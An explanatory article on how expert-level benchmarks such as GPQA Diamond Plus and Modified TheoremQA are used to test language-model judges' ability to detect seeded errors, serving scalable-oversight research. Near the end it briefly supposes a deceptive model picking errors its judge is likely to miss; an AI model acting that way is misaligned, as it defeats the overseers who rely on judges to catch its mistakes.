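# Using Expert-Level Benchmark Solutions to Measure Error Detection by Language-Model Judges

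## Expert questions, worked solutions and model judges

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write essays, code and mathematics. People also use them to check such work, for example to mark an exam answer or look for a gap in a proof. A model used this way is called a *judge*. Researchers test a judge by giving it solutions with known mistakes and counting how many it finds. The harder tests draw on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. In particular, they use graduate-level science and mathematics benchmarks whose question writers also wrote out the reasoning behind their answers. This written reasoning is called a *worked solution*, though some benchmarks call it an explanation or a rationale.

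### One trial

*TheoremQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a set of university-level problems, includes the following question. W(t) is a standard Brownian motion, a mathematical model of a particle that starts at zero and moves at random. What is the probability that W(1) + W(2) is greater than 2?

The judge sees this question with a worked solution beneath it. Suppose the solution is: "W(1) has variance 1 and W(2) has variance 2, so their sum has variance 3. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance 3 exceeds 2 with probability about 0.124." The judge has to answer "correct" or "flawed" and, if "flawed", describe the error.

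This invented solution is flawed. It adds the variances of W(1) and W(2), which works only for independent quantities, but the particle's position at time 2 depends on its position at time 1. Rewriting the sum as 2W(1) + (W(2) − W(1)) splits it into two independent parts with variances 4 and 1, so the true variance is 5 and the true probability is about 0.186. The *first error*, meaning the earliest wrong step, is the addition of the variances. The later steps follow correctly from it, and a reader who had forgotten the independence rule would find nothing to object to.

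Whoever built the test knows which solutions are flawed, so each trial has one of four outcomes. If the solution is flawed, the judge either flags it (a catch) or passes it (a miss). If the solution is correct, the judge either passes it correctly or flags it (a false alarm). The *catch rate* is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct solutions that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, since a judge that flags every solution has a perfect catch rate without distinguishing flawed solutions from correct ones.

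Getting the verdict right is *detection*, and saying correctly what the error is, or where it occurs, is *identification*. A judge that rejects the Brownian solution on the grounds that the final probability came from the wrong line of a table has detected the flaw but failed to identify it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) score the two separately in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of solutions with expert notes on their errors. A second model, the *matcher*, decides whether the error the judge describes is the one the expert described. They reason that if nobody knows what a judge objected to, its correct verdicts are weaker grounds for expecting it to do well on new material. Random guessing would also get half of the verdicts right, but it would not produce an explanation such as "these variables are not independent".

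### Two other jobs for a judge

People use the word "judge" for at least two other jobs, and a good score in either says little about the trial above.

In one of them, the judge compares a final answer with the *answer key*, the answer that a benchmark records as correct. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, use OpenAI's model o3-mini this way. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI explain that o3-mini checks a response against the key while allowing for differences of format, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. A judge can do this without knowing any chemistry. But it doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning gets full marks. The organizers knew this could happen, and when it did, they encouraged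 the question's author to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer choices.

In the other job, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. The preprint *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its own benchmark with CriticEval, which includes comparisons of this sort. When both solutions are flawed, a judge can still score a point by picking the better one. And if a test always pairs a right answer with a wrong one, the format itself reveals that one of them contains an error. The basic trial gives no such hint, because any solution the judge reads may be correct.

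### Why the material is expert-level

Recchia and colleagues note that much earlier research on supervising AI used grade-school word problems, summaries of long texts or artificially generated puzzles, and they doubt that these resemble the problems people will need help with. Most adults can check a grade-school sum, but a judge's accuracy matters most when the person relying on it can't tell whether it is right. Graduate-level questions put a lay reader in that position, while experts can still establish the correct answers.

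This work belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the aim as enabling humans to supervise superhuman AI accurately. Proposed methods include debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge; critique, in which a model points out possible flaws for a person to consider; and the prover-verifier game, in which a strong model must write solutions that a weaker one can check. Each depends at some point on a person or model recognizing a real error in a long argument. Researchers cannot test these methods on work that nobody can check, because nobody could mark the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) builds its research program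 around a workaround called *sandwiching*. The researcher picks a task on which a model beats unassisted non-experts but experts still do better, has the non-experts work with the model, and brings in the experts to score the outcome. A benchmark with expert-written solutions provides much of the expert input in advance, and the judge trials in this field use it.

### Where the questions and solutions come from

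Four benchmarks matter most here. Their makers set out to write hard questions, not to test judges, and included worked solutions to support the answer key. Some solutions were therefore checked much more carefully than others.

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and seven co-authors released in 2023. They had scalable oversight in mind, so they went to great lengths to show that outsiders could not answer the questions. Experts who held or were working toward a PhD in the field wrote questions with four options and explained the right answer. Two other experts from the same field then tried each question, and the question writer could revise it once, after the first expert's comments. Finally, three highly skilled people from other fields tried the question with unrestricted access to the web, spending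 more than half an hour on it on average. The work cost about $120,000, with experts earning close to $100 an hour.

This produced 546 questions, the *extended set*. The expert validators chose the author's answer 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%, where blind guessing would give 25%. The expert score looks low partly because experts make mistakes. The makers read the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the validator had admitted to a mistake or described one. Counting those cases as agreement adds about nine points, for a total of 74%. The remaining disagreements, up to 26% of the questions, include both bad questions and good ones that a validator got wrong without realizing it, in proportions that can't be determined from these numbers.

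Rein and colleagues then filtered the collection twice. The main set has 448 questions. The strictest subset, GPQA Diamond, which nearly everybody now uses, has 198. A question got into Diamond only if at most one of the three non-experts answered it correctly and either both expert validators did, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Leaderboards tend to confuse results for the whole collection with results for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, for instance, shows the 65% expert figure next to the 198 Diamond questions, though that figure describes the whole collection. Experts scored higher on Diamond because its questions were selected partly for having been answered correctly by experts.

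GPQA's weak point as a test of judges is that its validation covers answers, not explanations. A validator who picks option C has confirmed option C, possibly by a route quite unlike the question writer's, and occasionally for a wrong reason. That is decent evidence that the answer key is correct, but much weaker evidence that every line of the writer's explanation is correct.

To build *TheoremQA*, Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to propose university-level theorems, then had people with master's degrees and PhDs correct and extend the list. Nine domain experts then found questions on each theorem on websites or in books, or wrote their own. The dataset has 800 questions on 354 theorems in mathematics, physics, finance, and electrical engineering and computer science. Chen and colleagues told the experts to alter the questions they found, partly because models might have seen questions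 from the web during training. The answers also had to be in a form a program could mark, such as a number, a list of numbers or a yes or no, so a question whose answer was a matrix might become one about the matrix's trace. These changes are sensible, but an altered question no longer matches any solution that came with the original.

The paper's description of how the dataset was made mentions no second expert who solved or reviewed the questions afterwards. The closest check was a small trial in which four undergraduates had 24 hours and internet access to answer 20 randomly chosen questions. They got 12, 15, 18 and 19 right. Chen and colleagues took this as support for the idea that an expert should score 100%. Twenty questions are a small sample for that claim, though the best student's result does suggest that most of the sampled answer keys were correct.

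According to Recchia and colleagues, only 187 of the 800 questions in *TheoremQA* have detailed solutions by domain experts, and some of those solutions are images. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the dataset as having no solution steps, which is true of most of it. *AutoMathKG* (2025) reports that the copy of *TheoremQA* in MathInstruct, a collection of training data, contains reasoning written by GPT-4. Readers of a study that used "TheoremQA solutions" therefore need to know which kind it used, because the judge may have reviewed GPT-4's reasoning rather than an expert's.

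*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to submit each question with its answer and a detailed rationale, or worked solution, so that others could verify the answer. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone whose question was accepted was also offered co-authorship of the paper.

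The organizers first tested each question on a set of leading language models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then examined. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its author improve it. In the second round, the organizers and expert reviewers approved the final selection, from which they published 2,500 questions and kept others private.

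That is a serious process, but it is not GPQA's. A reviewer who grades a submission against a rubric does a different job from a validator who has to answer the question before seeing the key. The first hurdle also has an awkward side effect. A question with a wrong key is one that a competent model will "fail", so it gets past a filter of this kind more easily than a sound question does. (In a later review of some of the biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.)

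FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is the hardest of these benchmarks. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, while the hardest take several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page, the benchmark has held 338 problems since an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of them. OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. A model answers by submitting a short Python function that returns the result, so the marking involves no worked solution. Only twelve problems are public, which leaves outside researchers with few expert solutions to put in front of a judge. GPQA and *TheoremQA* are open to everyone, and *FindTheFlaws* adapts these two for its science and mathematics trials.

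### How well models now answer the questions

When these benchmarks were new, the questions were hard for models as well as for lay readers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond at the benchmark's release. GPT-4 scored 51% on *TheoremQA* in 2023 by writing programs that a computer then ran. Open-source models from that year scored below 15% on the same benchmark, where guessing scores 10%.

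Those numbers are out of date. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* archive, scores rise from about 50% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 73% for o1, 86% for GPT-5, and 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader as of September 1, 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Artificial Analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about 191 of the 198 questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, meaning that scores are so near the top that they no longer distinguish good models from one another.

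Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower, as expected of a test that excluded questions the models of the day could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The highest score in the January 2026 article is 25.3%, from GPT-5, which is now an old model.

For judge trials, the GPQA figures matter most. Lay readers find GPQA solutions as hard to follow as they did in 2023, but the strongest current models can answer nearly all of the questions unaided. A judge that has worked out its own answer can flag any solution with a different final answer without ever finding the incorrect step.

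## Making flawed versions of expert solutions

GPQA and TheoremQA come with solutions that experts believe to be correct. To test a judge, researchers also need flawed solutions and a reliable record of what is wrong with each one. They can collect solutions with unintentional mistakes (*natural errors*) and pay experts to find the mistakes, or they can insert mistakes into correct solutions (*seeded errors*). Recchia and colleagues used seeded errors for both benchmarks, and several of their choices affect how far a judge's score can be trusted.

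### What counts as an error

A solution can go wrong in several ways. The flawed solution to the Brownian-motion question made a *false step*, an untrue claim, when it added the variances. Another solution could calculate the variance correctly but report 0.168 instead of 0.186, giving a *wrong final answer* after sound reasoning. Marking against the answer key always catches a wrong final answer, but it catches a false step only if the step changes the answer.

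Other defects are harder to classify. Suppose the solution includes the step "W(1) and W(2) are each normal, so their sum is normal." The conclusion is true, but the reason is insufficient, since two normal variables can have a sum that is not normal. The sum is normal here because the positions of a Brownian particle at different times are *jointly* normal, a stronger property that the solution never mentions. This defect is a *justification gap*. A similar defect is a *missing assumption*, where the solution relies on something not given in the question. If the question had specified "a Brownian motion" without the word "standard", the variance of W(1) would not have to be 1, and a solution that used 1 would cover only a special case.

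Huang and Yang (2025) spell out this distinction for a model in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. Their system has language models write and then check proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checking model's instructions define a *critical error* as one that breaks the chain of logic, either through a fallacy (such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D) or through a false statement such as 2 + 3 = 6. A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the checker ignores everything that depends on the bad step but still examines independent parts of the proof, such as a separate case. After a gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and continues.

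That procedure works well for large gaps but less well for small ones. Huang and Yang concede that small gaps "may not even be well defined", because one reader may see a gap where another sees a concise argument. Their checker sometimes reported gaps that no mathematician would have worried about.

Errors can also be defined by whether people agree on them. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) restrict their benchmark to "objective" errors, which annotators can mark as present or absent with high agreement. They name four sources of such errors: invalid reasoning, disobeyed instructions, claims that the supplied text does not support, and false factual knowledge. For a worked solution in physics or mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge matter most. A definition based on agreement is convenient for test builders because it excludes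 anything experts would argue about, but a real reviewer spends much of the time on those borderline cases.

Conventions produce many of those borderline cases. A solution to the Brownian question can use W(0) = 0 without stating it, because "standard" Brownian motion starts at 0 by definition. Likewise, "log x" usually means the natural logarithm in a mathematics paper and the base-10 logarithm in a calculation of acidity, so a judge that flags a missing base in either place raises a false alarm. The Fourier transform is harder to judge because textbooks put its factor of 2π in different places, which leads to different answers to the same question. If the question doesn't specify a definition, a solution that disagrees with the answer key may still be correct. A reasonable rule is to allow any convention that a specialist would assume from the question, as long as the solution uses it consistently.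 Switching conventions partway through is a false step, even if each line would be right in some textbook.

Two errors can also cancel, leaving the final answer correct. The variance of a sum equals the two variances plus twice the *covariance*, a measure of how the two quantities move together. For a standard Brownian motion, the covariance of two positions is the earlier of the two times, so the positions at times 1 and 2 have a sum with variance 1 + 2 + 2 × 1 = 5. A solution that mistakenly uses the later time, 2, as the covariance and also forgets to double it gets 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and therefore the correct probability.

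This solution's final answer matches the answer key, but its reasoning contains two errors. Huang and Yang instruct their checker to take the strict view and reject a right answer that rests on flawed reasoning, which is the better rule for anyone who wants to rely on the reasoning. The same two errors applied to times 1 and 3 would give a variance of 7 instead of 6. But a lenient expert might say that the solver wrote down the doubled covariance and labeled it badly. A test builder who includes such a case needs to record whether its label is based on the strict or the lenient view.

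Recchia and colleagues avoid most of these disputes by focusing on errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. If a solution reaches option B but the answer key lists C, and the key is right, the solution must contain an error, and the only open question is where it is.

### GPQA Diamond Plus

For each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, Recchia and colleagues first had GPT-4 rewrite the question writer's explanation as a series of numbered steps. Annotators and judges can then refer to a step by its number, with less confusion about which sentence they mean.

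For each question, a model then drafted a flawed step-by-step solution that argued for one of the wrong choices. Because the questions were multiple choice, the model had a specific wrong answer to aim for, and annotators didn't have to debate whether the result was wrong enough.

Twenty expert validators then reviewed the drafts. They were told that the errors should be subtle and that the first error should be unambiguous. They modified 165 of the drafts (five out of six) and accepted the other 33. In the published list of datasets, Recchia and colleagues describe these flawed solutions as "expert-written". "Expert-edited" would be closer, since the experts revised existing drafts and left 33 of them unchanged.

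The review also changed the answer choices in 19 cases and led the team to set aside 7 questions, which left 191 pairs of one correct and one flawed solution. The full collection still contains all 396 solutions. Recchia and colleagues mark 382 of them as reliable, meaning that annotators verified the question and its choices as unambiguous. Experiments that do not filter for reliable solutions will include the seven rejected questions. Because some answer choices changed, a model's verdicts on GPQA Diamond Plus do not correspond exactly to its answers to the original Diamond questions. This matters to researchers who want to know whether a judge could have solved a question itself.

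### Modified TheoremQA

*TheoremQA* provided less material. Recchia and colleagues started with its 187 detailed expert solutions and ended with 95 pairs. Each pair consists of a correct and a flawed step-by-step solution, both generated by a model.

A loss on this scale is not surprising given what a usable pair requires. A solution stored as an image has to be transcribed accurately before anyone can edit it. A solution that names a theorem and states the result in one line has no intermediate step to corrupt. Even a long solution is unusable if its corrupted version contains no real error, or several errors with no clear first one. The problems also don't come with a list of wrong options, so the flawed solution has to reach a wrong number or a wrong yes or no through its own reasoning.

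Four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. In a benchmark that labeled solutions by their final answers, those four would have counted as correct.

All 190 solutions in the published set are labeled "reliable", whereas GPQA Diamond Plus includes some that are not. The selection therefore happened before publication, and users don't need to filter the questions themselves. But it also made the set smaller. With only 95 flawed solutions, each one a judge catches or misses changes its catch rate by about one percentage point, so small differences between two judges mean very little.

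### A seeded error and its annotation

An invented example illustrates such a pair. An electron starts with its spin up along the vertical axis. A first device measures the spin along an axis tilted 60° from the vertical, but nobody reads the result. A second device then measures the spin along the vertical. What is the probability that the second device finds "up"? The choices are (A) 5/8, (B) 9/16, (C) 3/4 and (D) 1.

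A correct solution in five steps might read:

1. If two axes are an angle θ apart, an electron with spin up along one gives "up" along the other with probability cos²(θ/2). For 60° this is 3/4.
2. The first device therefore registers "up" with probability 3/4 and "down" with probability 1/4.
3. After "up", the second device finds "up" with probability 3/4. After "down", it finds "up" with probability 1/4.
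4. The first device distinguishes the two routes whether or not anyone reads it, so their probabilities add: 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4.
5. The total is 10/16, or 5/8. The answer is A.

To seed an error, leave the first three steps alone and replace the last two:

4. Nobody reads the first device, so the two routes are indistinguishable and their amplitudes add: 3/4 + 1/4 = 1.
5. The probability is the square of the amplitude, which is 1. The answer is D.

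In quantum mechanics, an amplitude is the quantity that physicists square to get a probability. When nothing records which of two routes a particle took, they add the amplitudes before squaring, which explains why light passing through two slits forms bands. The flawed step applies this rule where it doesn't hold, because the first device leaves a record, and it makes no difference whether a person looks at it. A reader who has heard that observation matters in quantum mechanics may well find the flawed version more convincing than the correct one.

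The annotation needs more than the word "flawed":

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Flawed |
| First error | Step 4 |
| What is wrong | The first measurement distinguishes the two routes even if nobody reads it, so probabilities add, not amplitudes |
| Later steps | Step 5 follows from step 4 and adds no new error |
| Answers | The solution reaches D; the correct choice is A |

The description matters most for scoring whether a judge identified the error. A judge might flag a missing normalizing factor in step 4, which is the right step but the wrong error, and a matcher given only the step number would still give it credit. The entry on later steps is also useful, because a judge that flags only the squaring in step 5 has not found the error.

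A corruption can also leave the answer intact. Suppose the editor of the same solution had changed the rule in step 1 to cos²θ, the rule for polarized light passing through a filter. For 60° it gives 1/4 instead of 3/4. The probabilities of "up" and "down" swap places in steps 2 and 3, and the total is 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4, which is still 5/8. At 45° the same change would have altered the answer from 3/4 to 1/2. An editor who doesn't finish the calculation won't notice whether the error changes the answer, and neither will a model that drafts a false step and then copies the original ending.

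### How the alteration can show

A judge can do well on seeded errors without detecting them, because altered solutions may differ from sound ones in ways unrelated to the error. Length is one possible cue. In a sample pair that Recchia and colleagues print, the flawed version has one more step than the correct one. A judge that sees one solution at a time can't compare the two versions, but it could exploit a difference that is consistent across the dataset. The risk is greatest for a judge trained on part of the data and tested on the rest.

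Having GPT-4 rewrite the correct explanations removes the most obvious stylistic cue. Without that step, the correct solutions would have been in the experts' prose and the flawed ones in a model's, so a judge could have told them apart by style alone. But experts modified 165 of the flawed drafts, and if they edited the correct versions less heavily, a judge could still use signs of human editing to identify flawed solutions.

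McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI checked for such giveaways in a related project, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They then trained other models, of various sizes, solely to detect whether a piece of code had been altered in this way. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. If the contractors had left an obvious mark, such as an odd comment or a change of formatting, a small model should have been able to detect it.

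Another of their results supports this. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these classifiers was most confidently wrong, the separate models that wrote critiques still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So in those cases at least, the critics were not relying on whatever had misled the classifier. The same check would be easy to run on GPQA Diamond Plus, ideally with the question hidden so that the classifier had little besides style to use.

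Altered text can also clash with the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had models write contradictions into 257 papers from AI conferences, producing 1,164 altered versions. Human raters judged 50 of the contradictions and found that only 8% sounded obviously AI-written, but 34% did not fit well with the neighboring sentences. Teo and colleagues point out that a contradiction tends to disrupt a passage whether a person or a model writes it.

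The electron example would have this weakness if step 2 also included the statement that the first device leaves the electron in one of two definite states. A judge could then notice that step 4 contradicts step 2 without knowing which was right. A careful editor would remove that statement. But if the editor also added to step 2 that "both possibilities remain open", experts could reasonably disagree about whether the first error was in step 2 or step 4.

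### Too easy or too contestable

Errors that are both subtle and unambiguous are hard for validators to supply. A blatant error is easy to agree on but tests very little. As errors get subtler, more of them look like gaps, or like loose wording that a generous reader would forgive.

Recchia and colleagues showed OpenAI's model o3 the correct and flawed solutions together, labeled as such, and asked it to describe the first error. Its description agreed with the annotation in 90.5% of cases for Modified TheoremQA, but in only 78.5% for GPQA Diamond Plus, even though finding where two versions diverge ought to be fairly easy. Some of the disagreements will be o3's mistakes, and others will come from the matcher that compared the descriptions. But some very likely come from annotations that another expert would dispute, and Recchia and colleagues take the results as a sign that the location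 of an error can be ambiguous even when both versions are known. Agreement was lower for the dataset whose instructions put the most emphasis on subtlety, as one would expect if making errors subtle conflicts with making their location clear.

Modulo Research, where Recchia works, says on its project page that most of the flaws were meant to be hard to detect, but that their difficulty differs substantially between datasets and between items. An average catch rate therefore mixes errors that almost any judge would notice with errors that few would.

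Teo and colleagues first picked sentences at random and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the surrounding paragraph to create a contradiction. Some contradictions affected a claim in the abstract and others a trivial detail of implementation, yet each would have counted as one error. Instead of choosing at random, they then had another model map each paper's argument, linking the main claims to the evidence and methods that supported them. They measured an error's severity by the number of links between the altered statement and the nearest main claim. Reviewing systems caught fewer contradictions as that distance grew, so the measure reflected a real difference between errors. The same idea would apply to worked solutions, though they are much shorter than papers, because an error in a step on which the answer depends is more serious than one in a passing remark.

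McAleese and colleagues instead controlled difficulty by giving the contractors access to a model that wrote critiques and asking them to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce the rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the researchers and the models. The drawback is that this ties difficulty to one model at one time. The team had to update the critique model twice during data collection, and a current model may catch bugs that a 2024 model missed.

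### One model's idea of a mistake

When a model drafts the errors, the dataset also reflects that model's habits. For example, in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators looked at programs with errors and guessed whether a student or a model had written each one. They mistook 164 of the 196 model-written programs for student work. They also rated the model's errors as more plausible than the students' real ones (4.27 against 3.78 on average).

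The model's errors were neater and less varied than the students' errors. Nearly half of its programs had a fault in the logic of a condition, and about another fifth had a fault at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one item too early. These are the self-contained mistakes that textbooks use as examples. Raters found the artificial errors plausible because each one looked like a single recognizable misconception. An expert who reviews seeded errors one at a time, as the GPQA Diamond Plus validators did, could therefore approve every one and still end up with an unrepresentative collection.

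The validators' editing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Someone who improves a draft will often keep its central idea and make the wording less obvious. The 33 drafts that they left unchanged presumably contain the kind of error that the drafting model tends to produce. A judge from the same model family might be unusually good or unusually bad at detecting these errors, and an average score would not show which.

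Narrow errors do the most damage in training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to recognize and correct artificial errors in multiplication and Sudoku did far worse on errors that arose naturally in their own work. For the Gemma and Llama models, the gap remained above 40 percentage points. These are toy tasks, and testing a judge on seeded errors differs from training it on them, but the result suggests that skill at one kind of error may not carry over to another.

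### The case for seeding

Despite these problems, researchers seed errors mainly because they then know what the error is. With an unaltered solution, a judge may object to something obscure, and the person scoring the judge has to work out whether the objection is sound, which can be as hard as the original problem. With a seeded error, the scorer can compare the objection with a description of the error. McAleese and colleagues found that people who rated critiques agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. They also note that many ordinary answers contain no serious problem, so experts would spend much of their time reading work that doesn't help measure a critic's ability to find bugs.

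Pairing also makes the two groups equally difficult and keeps their subjects the same, because each question in GPQA Diamond Plus appears once with a correct solution and once with a flawed one. If researchers collected natural errors, the flawed solutions would tend to come from the hardest questions, and a judge could earn a respectable score by calling solutions on difficult topics flawed. With equal numbers of each kind, a judge that calls everything flawed gets exactly half of its verdicts right. However, half is a very high *base rate*, the share of solutions that are flawed, and the share may be far lower in real work.

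However, seeding an error does not guarantee that it is the only one, because the expert explanation or the model's rewriting of it may contain others. In the sample pair that Recchia and colleagues print, the second step of the solution labeled correct ends in an equality that is false as written. A judge that pointed this out would be right, but the scoring would count it as a false alarm.

Another risk is that the judge has seen the original solution. Teo and colleagues count it as an advantage of seeding that a web search cannot find the error directly, because they created the error themselves. But they acknowledge that a system could find the original paper online and compare the two. GPQA and *TheoremQA* are public, so a model that memorized the original explanation during training could make a similar comparison.

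### The case against, and the reply

Kamoi and colleagues object that artificial mistakes cannot show how well a model detects errors in realistic settings. They instead collected natural errors by giving GPT-4 and Llama 2 tasks that the models often failed. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours annotating the 900 responses.

To make this feasible, though, they kept to high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. They ruled out tasks that require expert knowledge, such as those in GPQA, because these are too difficult for annotators and for the benchmark's later users. Their objection may be right, but their remedy was not designed for graduate-level solutions. Someone who wants natural errors in such solutions has to pay specialists to find them, and specialists miss some.

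The evidence is mixed on whether seeded errors are easier or harder to catch than natural ones. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, seeded bugs were more severe than natural ones and harder for people to catch. In the study by Teo and colleagues, every reviewing system did worse on real mistakes than on seeded ones. Their own system caught more than 70% of the seeded contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. On papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a concern similar to the stated error in 26% of cases and matched the error exactly in 16%.

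Both comparisons are imperfect. A human rater had already noticed the natural bugs in the OpenAI study, so the hardest ones were missing from the start. The withdrawn papers came mainly from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine-learning papers. Some of the authors' notes, such as one that cites only a flaw in Lemma 9, were also too vague to match against anything. Still, the two studies show that "seeded" is too broad a category to predict how hard an error is to catch. A bug that contractors keep revising until a critic misses it is much harder to catch than a contradiction a model creates by rewriting one sentence. GPQA Diamond Plus lies between these, because models draft its flawed solutions and experts revise them. A judge's catch rate on it is therefore better suited to comparing judges than to estimating how many mistakes a judge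 would miss in ordinary work.

Recchia and colleagues accept that putting flaws into solutions is inevitably somewhat artificial. But they say that experts validated the errors, and that models made some of the errors in *FindTheFlaws*, including all of those in its medical dataset, because of their own limits. They also suggest that expert-curated flaws may include kinds of error that a model trained to deceive would not produce on its own.

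Recchia and colleagues most want to know how well judges would cope with a model that tries to mislead or has learned to win debates, and they acknowledge that such a model's errors may follow a different pattern from the seeded ones. This gap concerns them more than the one between seeded errors and honest mistakes. Natural errors do not close it, because a deceptive model might choose errors that the judge is likely to miss, while a model that makes an honest mistake does not. Recchia and colleagues propose that future versions of the data should come closer to what adversarial training would produce. McAleese and colleagues had suggested a similar next step for code, which was to train models to insert the bugs, in the hope that the results would look more like a model's usual output than a contractor's edits do.

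## Telling flawed solutions from correct ones

Every detection score comes from counting the four possible outcomes of a trial: catches, misses, false alarms and correct passes. The common measures combine these counts differently:

- Catch rate = catches ÷ (catches + misses)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)
- Precision = catches ÷ (catches + false alarms), the share of flags that are right
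- F1 = 2 × catches ÷ (2 × catches + misses + false alarms)
- Balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the catch rate (the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags), which is low if either one is low. It doesn't count the correct solutions that the judge passes. Balanced accuracy averages the catch rate and the share of correct solutions that the judge passes, so a judge that flags everything gets 50% no matter what share of the solutions is flawed.

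In these formulas, a flawed solution is the "positive" case, meaning what the judge is meant to detect. Recchia and colleagues instead count correct solutions as positive, so in their tables "recall" is the share of correct solutions that a judge passes, and "specificity" is the catch rate.

Researchers have no settled convention for whether flawed or correct solutions count as positive. *FaithSieve* (2026), which tests judges on mathematical proofs, counts flawed proofs as positive, so a false-positive rate of 20% would mean that the judge rejects a fifth of the correct proofs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, count correct solutions as positive, so the same rate would mean that the judge accepts a fifth of the wrong solutions. The choice of convention affects F1 but not balanced accuracy.

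### Three judges on the same solutions

For the March 2025 preprint of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues ran five models as judges. The table compares three of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the 191 reliable pairs in GPQA Diamond Plus. The last two rows separate a judge's skill from how readily it flags solutions as flawed, and their formulas are below.

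| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 95.8% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 62.3% | 34.1% | 44.5% |
| Precision | 60.6% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
| F1, correct solutions positive | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| F1, flawed solutions positive | 0.742 | 0.717 | 0.797 |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.8% | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.87 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.02 | −0.13 | −0.80 |

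The catch rates, false-alarm rates, and F1 scores of 0.531 and 0.691 come from the preprint. The other figures follow from the rates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 183 of the 191 flawed solutions (96%) and 119 of the 191 correct ones. It passed the other 8 flawed solutions and 72 correct ones. Its score on the published measure, F1 with correct solutions as the positive class, is 2 × 72 ÷ (2 × 72 + 8 + 119), or 0.531. A judge that passed all 382 solutions would score higher, at 0.667, despite catching no errors.

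Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves ahead of GPT-4o, 0.742 to 0.717, when flawed solutions are the positive class. Either choice of positive class is valid, but the resulting scores measure different things, and treating flawed solutions as positive is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a judge finds errors.

The published measure also gives GPT-4o and o3-mini similar scores, although GPT-4o missed 48 flawed solutions and o3-mini missed 8. Recchia and colleagues describe the two models' detection scores as comparable and note that GPT-4o does worse when it has to identify the error. Part of that gap must come from detection, because a judge that accepts a flawed solution as correct has usually not identified any error in it.

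The 2026 conference version of the study adds three newer judges, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best F1 rises to 0.799 on GPQA Diamond Plus, where o3 led, and is 0.872 on Modified TheoremQA. Both scores again treat correct solutions as positive, and neither score is enough to determine how many errors the judge missed. On the 95 pairs of Modified TheoremQA, a judge could score 0.872 by catching every error and raising about 22 false alarms, or by raising no false alarms and missing 28 errors.

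### Skill and readiness to flag

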